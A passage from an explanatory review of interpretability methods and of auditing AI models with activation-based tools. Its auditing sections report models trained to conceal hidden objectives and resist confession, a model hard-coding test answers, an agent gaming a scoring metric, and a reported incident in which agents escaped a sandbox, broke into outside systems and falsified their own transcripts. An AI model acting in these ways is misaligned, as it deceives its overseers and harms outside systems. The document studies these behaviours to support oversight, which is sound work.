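Ablation removes the neuron's contribution. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt, saves the word scores, then runs the prompt again with the neuron fixed at zero or at an average value. A fall in the score of "Paris" suggests that the answer depended on the neuron.

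Activation patching uses a value from another prompt instead:

1. Run the clean prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, and save the neuron's value.
2. Run the altered prompt, about the Colosseum, and save the word scores.
3. Run the altered prompt again, replacing the neuron's value with the saved one.
4. Compare the scores from steps 2 and 3.

For steering, the researcher adds a fixed amount to the neuron, here 6, while the model reads the Colosseum prompt.

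| Run | Neuron | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, unchanged | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Colosseum, unchanged | 2 | 6 | 14 | −8 |
| Ablation: Eiffel Tower, neuron at the average of the two prompts | 4 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Patching: Colosseum, neuron at its Eiffel Tower value | 6 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Steering: Colosseum, 6 added to the neuron | 8 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

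Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the difference between the two scores, because the probability of the right answer can hide components that work against it. They report the share of the difference that the patch restores:

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{patched}} - D_{\mathrm{altered}}}{D_{\mathrm{clean}} - D_{\mathrm{altered}}} = \frac{4-(-8)}{8-(-8)} = 0.75.$$

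The altered prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates where the model processes the landmark. Patching between English and Italian versions of the Colosseum prompt would locate where it processes the language. Neither would find a component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as one signalling that a place name comes next.

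### Replacement values that no text produces

Zero has no special meaning for most activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes zero ablation as outside the model's normal range by construction. For example, setting the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero nearly halved the model's accuracy, although they contain almost no information about the text.

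Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. If a neuron has the value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then replacing it with $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

The dose is 1 for the original value, 0 at the midpoint, where nothing distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 for the partner's value. In the Eiffel Tower example, setting the neuron to zero gives

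$$\lambda = \frac{2(4 - 0)}{2 - 6} = -2.$$

This reverses and doubles the signal instead of removing it. If the score difference is linear in the dose, as it is in the table, it falls from 8 to −10, which favours "Rome" more strongly than the Colosseum prompt does. If the neuron's average over a large text collection is 5, ablating it to that average gives a dose of 0.5 and a difference of 5. The two ablations therefore reduce the difference by 18 and 3, compared with 6 at the midpoint.

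Adding random noise to the input causes similar trouble. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. The largest patching effect was two to five times as high when they added noise to the subject's embeddings as when they swapped in another subject. On a different task, the noise made a helpful attention head look harmful.

As a control, the researcher should repeat the ablation with replacement values from several real, comparable prompts, because results vary a good deal with the prompt that supplies the values. The researcher should also ablate other components of the same kind in the same layer, to see whether the chosen one matters more.

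### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared each layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the answer's score through the unembedding, with its total effect, the amount the score falls when the layer is ablated. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer also removes input that later layers need. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more.

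This is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%. At that rate, the loss of 6 in the Eiffel Tower example would shrink to 1.8. But a researcher cannot correct for self-repair by assuming a fixed percentage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several model families when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary text. Its size varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

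Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent repair occurs because some later neurons always subtract part of the signal, and ablation removes the subtraction along with the signal. Suppose the Eiffel Tower neuron adds 8 to the score difference and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 2. Ablating the Eiffel Tower neuron removes both effects, so the difference falls by 6. Someone who had expected it to fall by 8 would conclude that the later neuron had restored 2, when it had only stopped subtracting.

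The two accounts predict different responses to partial ablation. A backup that switches on should stay the same until the signal is weak and then change, whereas a constant opposition should change in proportion to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed:

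$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the directions, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This is good evidence for constant opposition in these directions, but the researchers had chosen them because their output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 small, on a different task, only seven of the ten attention heads tested fitted the law, so some self-repair may work in another way.

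To check for compensation, the researcher can hold later components at their original values during the ablation. In the example, the loss would then be 8 instead of 6. If an ablation that seemed to have no effect has a large one when later components are held fixed, the ablated component mattered and the later ones had compensated for its removal.

### Patching along a single direction

Researchers often want to test one direction instead of a whole activation. To patch prompt A into prompt B along a direction $v$, they change only that part of B's activation:

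$$h'_B = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can give exactly the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use. Its smallest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The second number is always zero, so the output is $x$, and the first number has no effect on the output.

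Patching from input 5 into input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, but the network carries it in the third number, which the patch didn't change. The patch used a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which is otherwise inactive.

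The same thing happened with the two landmarks. Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by training a direction to change the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP block's second matrix ignores. Patching the block's whole activation also had almost no effect, so the fact was probably not there.

They ran the same checks on GPT-2 small with sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before the name of the person John gives something to. The model correctly completes them with "Mary". They patched from a sentence with the first two names swapped. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name, so 100% means the preference disappeared and a negative value means it grew.

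| Patch | MLP activation, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction fails both checks and the residual stream direction passes them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the three-number network, rotating the coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the real one, so the distinction there is partly a matter of description. They argue that this doesn't carry over to real models, where a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

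A larger effect does not mean that a direction is better. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that directions trained to produce the counterfactual answer changed the output significantly more than the whole activation did at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small models. For example, suppose that switching prompts moves an activation by (1, 0), and that the answer's score rises by the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole activation raises the score by 1. Patching along (0.92, 0.38) moves the activation by about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the score by 1.21, because it also changes the second coordinate, which switching prompts does not change.

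Training that rewards a larger effect will find directions whose effect exceeds that of patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the method but trained it to match the whole-activation effect, most of the excess went away. They recommend reporting the whole-activation effect beside that of any learned direction. But this comparison measures only the size of the effect. The residual stream direction in the table also has a larger effect than the whole activation, yet it passed the other checks.

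### Steering and random directions

A steering experiment can push an activation further than any text would. In the first table, steering raised the neuron to 8, above its value on either prompt, and made the model favour "Paris" more strongly than the Eiffel Tower prompt did. A big enough push may change the output simply by disrupting the model.

A random direction of the same length is the basic control, but directions of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts, so Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also matched the side effect. They measured it on a set $N$ of unrelated sentences by

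$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's predictions for the next token without and with steering. The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of every direction until $K$ reached the same small value.

In one experiment, researchers steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. The table shows the rise in such answers on questions to which the models had given different wrong answers on different attempts.

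| Model | "Unknown" direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44 points | 7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 points | 9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 points | 1 point |

On one measure the direction clearly did more than disturb the models, but on another it did not. The second measure used questions that a model first answered wrongly but got right at least once in five further attempts. Steering with the direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these in the three models, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each figure is based on 33 to 71 questions, so the differences are well within chance. Without the random directions as a control, the corrections could look like the recovery of hidden knowledge, but answers that the model was already unsure of seem to change under almost any disturbance.

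### Do probing and steering favour the same directions?

Researchers often take a direction from a probe and steer with it. A probe's weights, however, also correct for noise shared between coordinates, so they can point well away from the difference between the class means. Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment measured what this costs. They built a series of directions between the two,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

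where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class and $I$ is the identity matrix. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the dose above.) A small $\lambda$ gives a direction like a probe's, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They tested truthfulness, with answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, with 2,000 Yelp reviews, in the same three models at about 44% of their depth.

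Probing worked best when $\lambda$ was about one to three times the average variance per coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gave directions much closer to the difference of means. The best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers repeated the test at ten depths.

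How much this matters depends on the concept and the texts. The table shows the steering effect of the direction with $\lambda$ equal to the average variance, as a fraction of the effect of the difference of means. In the original experiment, the researchers used different texts for the probe and for steering. The last column comes from a control in which the texts matched.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
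|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, the probe-like direction was much weaker in five of the six cases. The exception was Gemma on truthfulness, where the difference of means had lost two thirds of its effect. The difference of means is therefore a better default for steering than a probe's weights, though not always the best choice. Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in the scores of answers and words, and these changes may not change what the model writes.

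Bigelow and colleagues found the same difference in their study of story emotions. Adding a probe's weights at a single layer did not change the model's ratings, but adding the difference of means did. Probes at later layers showed that the effect of the added weights faded within a few layers, which the researchers attribute to self-repair. When they added probe weights at layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output.

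Self-repair cannot be the whole explanation, since the later layers did not cancel the difference of means. Adding the probe's weights may have moved the activation mostly in directions that later layers do not use. The probe's score at the steered layer would still rise, because adding a probe's own weights to an activation always raises its score. Steering eight layers also adds more in total than steering one, so a fair comparison would include a stronger push at a single layer and random directions at all eight.

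### What positive and negative results support

If patching an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt brings back "Paris", the activation contains something that distinguishes the two prompts, and the later layers can use it to produce the answer. The patched component may not have worked out the city itself. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron recognises the combination. Patching the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects the information the head copied.

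Patching in the opposite direction, from the altered prompt into the clean one, tests whether the activation is necessary for the answer, whereas the first patch tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer. If the answer needs two components, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one works, but corrupting only one has no effect. A researcher who runs only one kind of patch can therefore miss components that the other would find.

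| Test | A positive result that passes its control supports | A negative result may also mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, or patching altered into clean | On these prompts, the answer depends on the component | Another component can do the same job, or later layers compensated |
| Patching clean into altered | The activation is enough to restore the answer | The answer also needs a component that is still in its altered state |
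| Steering | The model's behaviour can respond to this direction | The layer, strength or direction was wrong |

Steering is the weakest evidence that a model normally uses a direction, because adding the direction may create an activation that no text would produce. The evidence is stronger if the effect appears at strengths found in real activations, and if replacing the activation's value along the direction with the value from another prompt changes the answer as predicted. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the kinds of prompt tested.

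A negative result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. A researcher can check this by running the replay test with the same patching code. A negative result is also stronger evidence when the data rule out all but very small effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 sites where a trained direction changed the output but patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when they patched it together with another part of the sentence. At half of these sites, the upper confidence limit for the effect of patching the whole activation was no more than about 0.1% of the effect of changing the entire prompt. This is good evidence that the model makes almost no use of those sites for the task, even though a trained direction can change the output there.

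## How much expertise does the work take, and can tools or AI agents supply it?

With public software libraries, a researcher can run a probe or a lens in a few lines of code. It is harder to choose what to record, notice when a result is spurious and design an experiment that could refute it. The table lists the skills this takes and errors that each one prevents.

| Skill | Errors it prevents |
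|---|---|
| Reading model code | Saving the normalised copy of the residual stream, or one mixture of several streams, as if it were the whole stream |
| Knowing tokenisers and chat templates | Recording a padding token, or a text without the markers that the model normally receives |
| Linear algebra | Giving a meaning to a single stream coordinate, or treating a probe's weights as the concept's pattern |
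| Statistics | Reporting the best of 32 layers as if it were the only one tested, or counting ten answers to one question as ten independent results |
| Experimental design | Mistaking a detector of question format for a detector of evaluation awareness |
| Causal testing | Concluding that the model uses a concept because a probe can read it |
| Knowledge of the subject | Labelling an honest mistake as a lie, or overlooking the ruler in a clinical photograph |
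| Describing features | Naming a feature after its strongest passages only, or after its inputs when its main role is to predict the next word |
| Knowing each tool's faults | Believing a name that an activation explainer made up, or taking a missing sparse autoencoder feature for a missing concept |

A team can divide these skills. A dermatologist can check the labels for a skin-cancer classifier without reading the recording code. But whoever draws the conclusion has to know which of these errors their teammates have ruled out.

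### Human auditors

For an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). They then asked four teams that knew nothing about the model's training to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that only the three teams with the weights and training data detected the hidden objective. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

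The fourth team lacked both the activations and the training data, so the game does not show that reading activations explains the result. AI agents that later audited a similar model did well by searching only the training documents. Only one team had restricted access, so a difference in skill could also explain the result. The game is hard to repeat with people because auditors are scarce and those who have learned the answer cannot play again.

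### Experts against automated descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared people with software on a narrower task, describing SAE features. They started with Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI that uses a language model to describe features based on the passages that activate them. Delphi described 50 features from Gemma-2-2B, and they judged 19 of the descriptions to be failures. Seven missed part of what activated the feature or covered too much, seven described inputs when the feature's effect on the output would have explained it better, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong.

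They then built an agent that could look at weaker activations, write test sentences, steer the model and revise its description. They also asked interpretability researchers to describe features using Neuronpedia, which let them test prompts and steer the model. The table shows average scores on 27 features.

| Descriptions from | Detection | Fuzzing | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
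| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 13 |

In detection, a language model uses only the description to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether marked tokens activate the feature. Both scores measure how well another language model can apply a description. They don't measure whether the description explains what the feature does to the output or is easy for a person to understand.

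Delphi described one feature as "The phrase 'so far'", and this description scored 97.5% on detection. The human description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Someone applying the human description literally would still have marked every passage with "so far", so the gap probably reflects the scorer's difficulty with a longer description. For another feature, an expert's description of its role in predicting words related to applications scored 55%, while Delphi's description of its inputs scored 85.5%.

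The agent pursued higher scores in ways that did not improve its understanding. It rarely used the steering tool, which could have shown effects on the output but did not raise the score. In one run, it reworded a description 45 times for a 2% gain without investigating further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both the agent and Delphi.

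Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human descriptions better, but they judge them by the same criteria the experts wrote them to meet. One human description scored 30.5%, well below chance, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. In a fairer comparison, people would read each description, then predict both when the feature is active and what happens when a researcher changes it. Until someone runs that comparison, the result shows only that experts are worse at writing descriptions for this scorer, which is a small part of interpreting activations.

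Expert labels also contain errors and vague wording. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to that token in only 42% of cases. The original label came from a study of a single task, so general text is a harsh test, but the agent had not found the pattern consistently in its experiments either. In *ICA Lens* (2026), a second expert reviewed the first expert's labels. Some changes were small, such as "Gaming language" to "video-game discourse". But "Scientific research, Citation" became "scientific reference-title final period", which names a punctuation mark instead of a subject.

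### How people learn the work

Mentored projects are one way to enter the field. Parkhamchuk and Payne did their study in SPAR, a research programme that pairs participants with a mentor. Ayonrinde led the development of an improved Jacobian lens through Anthropic's Fellows Program. The original lens gives all token positions equal weight in its average, although some contribute mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and learns how much weight to give it, which mostly means discarding the noisy groups (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). It found intermediate concepts more reliably in their tests. The code, the finished lenses and an online demonstration are public, so a beginner can try the method before learning to build it.

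Published guides cover individual methods. For example, the two guides to activation patching by Nanda and coauthors explain how to choose the altered prompt and what conclusions each result supports. Teaching tools can introduce the subject to people with no background in AI. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a study in which 61 such people each used one of two interactive tools. Each session took about an hour, including surveys and a knowledge test.

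Research-level judgement takes much longer to develop. *DECODE* (2026) asked three experts to find faults in automated descriptions of SAE features, and chose in-depth case studies over a controlled experiment partly because the task needs "substantial domain knowledge". The experts had one to three years of interpretability experience and still received a 30-minute tutorial first. Because all three were chosen for their experience, the study doesn't establish how much is necessary, but a newcomer is unlikely to be ready for this kind of checking after an introductory course.

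Feedback is hard to get because nobody knows the right answer for most real features, but a learner can practise on models whose workings are known. Sheshadri and colleagues have released 56 models with planted behaviours. Another public benchmark, described below, has 84 small transformers with a documented function for each relevant component. Each model is a fair test only once, since the learner then knows the answer, but there are enough for repeated practice. A mentor is still useful for judging whether a question is worth asking, because the question is already chosen in these exercises.

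### What laboratories now want from interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks into understandable parts and explaining how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors will have to rely more on activations if models write down less of what they compute.

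The other main priority is finding out why models misbehave. Recent incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere include attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they must explain their findings to the public. They need causal testing and clear writing as much as skill with any one tool.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Its *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* argues that the skills and tastes of interpretability researchers transfer well to neglected safety problems outside the traditional field. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks.

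### What AI agents achieve in audits

Researchers can use the models in AuditBench to repeat an auditing game with AI agents as the players. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama-3.3-70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents about the model, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

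The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. It ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text without a chat template, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
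| Having the model write the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and the agent received all the replies. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded no more often than with chat alone. Steering is the only tool in the table that uses activations. The activation-based tools not in the table were a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles.

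How much these five tools helped the agent depended on how the target model had been trained. Among models given the milder training against confession, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on invented documents, but made almost no difference on those trained on example conversations. On models given the other training against confession, which explicitly penalised confessions, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

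### From a tool's output to a conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues call the main failure a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

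Other tools distracted the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated. Agents with Petri's summaries sent the model about a third as many test prompts as agents with chat alone. They found one behaviour much more often, but missed others that the chat-only agents usually found.

The agent sometimes had relevant evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The SAE features included some for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for this kind of cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent called this sycophancy.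 A person with the same evidence might make the same mistake, but someone who knew how models cheat on coding tests would have a better question to ask.

The tools sometimes helped a lot. When a model was biased against AI regulation, chat alone revealed the bias in 1 of 16 runs, SAEs in 8 and activation oracles in 14. But two of the prompting tools revealed it in 15, so the bias could also be found without reading activations.

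The success rates overstate the agents' usefulness in one respect, because an agent with the right answer among ten guesses may also have made up to nine wrong ones, and a real auditor would have to test them all. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on behaviours planted by narrow training may not carry over to those that arise naturally.

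Evidence about newer tools is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders helped agents on their benchmark, and they also used the autoencoders in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. But Barez and colleagues cite later work in which activation oracles did not clearly help interpretability agents. These results need not conflict, since they concern different tools, models and tasks, but an auditor can't assume that a tool that works in isolation will improve an investigation.

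### Agents that explain circuits

Agents can also design the experiments themselves. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers built to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. For each of 163 components, the agent had to:

1. observe the component's attention patterns or activations,
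2. propose what it does,
3. test the proposal by ablation or patching, and return to the second step if the test refuted it.

The agent then assigned each component one of five roles and described the whole task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on roles, at 79%, well above the 44% (72/163) that always answering with the most common role would have scored. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on tasks, at 83%. The best score for describing what components did was lower, at 0.59 out of 1.

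The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but failed more often in the third step. Some wrote incomplete tests or code that did not run, and others stopped before settling on a hypothesis. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a case study on real arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, Claude correctly explained 8 of 10 components.

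Haklay and colleagues found that letting an agent choose its experiments brought no consistent benefit. Across six published circuits, their agent averaged 14 tool calls per component but matched the published explanations about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. Both systems ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, so their agreement with experts may overstate what they worked out from the evidence. Khan and colleagues reduced this risk by using circuits that are not well known.

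For now, agents can do much of the repetitive work, such as describing thousands of features or running a first set of patches. At Parkhamchuk and Payne's cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, describing a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $6,400 to $28,000. A person still has to check whether each experiment could have refuted the claim, because agents are least reliable at this.

### What outside evaluators can see

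An outside evaluator with all the skills in the table may still be unable to use them without enough access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | Consequence for work on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with written reasoning | No recordings |
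| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations | Probes may be possible, but not ablation, patching or steering |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model without copying its weights | All the methods, through the developer's systems |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and further training | All the methods, on the evaluator's own computers |
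| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | A way to confirm what the activations suggest |

Authors draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues include it only at deeper levels. An evaluator should therefore ask for specific abilities, such as replacing an activation at a chosen layer, rather than a level of access.

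The case for deeper access is that nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An evaluator who can read and change the activations can check whether a good answer came from a faulty internal process.

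An incident at OpenAI shows what investigators lack without such access. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days on site and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful changes in about 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators could not send prompts to the main model involved, and METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "activation". Activations might not have settled the matter, because, as Google DeepMind's team wrote in a passage Henry quotes, most existing techniques struggle with large models doing long tasks as agents.

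### The objection to deeper access

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always get black-box access, and more only when the question requires it. Auditors have limited money and technical expertise, and a test of inputs and outputs is cheaper. It also works on any architecture, so it does not need rewriting when the developer changes the design. Its results are direct evidence of how the system behaves, while evidence from the internals is less conclusive. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests miss some problems, but think auditors often don't need full access to the development process.

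The success of prompting tools in AuditBench supports part of this argument. But those tools require more than ordinary chat access, because the evaluator must be able to remove the chat template or write the start of the model's answer. With chat alone, the agent succeeded about a third of the time. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so neither side of the debate has a reliable method for those models.

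Outside evaluators also have limited time. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, while under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A week is too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones, let alone to train an SAE and check its features. But longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

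Security is the third concern. An evaluator with activations and gradients could reconstruct parts of the model, and leaked details of its safeguards could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, with accounts that expire and logs of every action. These measures make deeper access safer but no easier to use. An evaluator who doesn't know enough statistics to recognise a spurious probe would gain little from white-box access and would be likely to find more spurious probes.

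### What a developer could supply with the activations

A developer can reduce the expertise and time that an evaluator needs by preparing the recordings properly. The earlier sources of error suggest what to include:

- **Recording details.** The evaluator needs the model version, the recording code, the layer numbering, the numerical precision, and whether each vector comes from before or after normalisation. Models with several residual streams need the complete state.
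- **The exact tokens.** Each activation should come with its token and position, including template markers and padding. Withholding the text to protect privacy would make most analyses impossible and might not protect it, since activation explainers can recover some of the text.
- **Reference activations.** A large, varied sample of ordinary text lets the evaluator estimate the mean, the covariance and the typical vector length.
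- **A replay service.** The evaluator could send back a saved activation, changed or unchanged, and receive the resulting word scores. This would allow both the replay test and causal tests without releasing the weights.
- **Comparison models.** A copy from before the training under investigation helps to show what that training changed. A copy with random weights helps to show which patterns come from the text alone.
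- **Searchable training data.** Without it, an evaluator could only have suspected the mistranslated examples behind Claude's unexpected replies in Russian.

Comparing a model's activations with those of an earlier copy is especially promising. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an AI agent compared activations from before and after further training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, so the method may work less well on a model whose faults developed gradually during long, varied training.

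Developers could also supply finished probes, lenses, SAEs or activation explainers, which would save the evaluator weeks of work. Each would need to come with its error rates on new kinds of text, its false alarms on ordinary use and a list of known blind spots. The evaluator should be able to check these figures, so the developer could provide several altered copies of the model, some with a planted behaviour and some without, and let the evaluator see which ones the tools flag. The developer should plant the behaviours using different training methods, because in AuditBench the tools that helped with one kind of model often failed on another.
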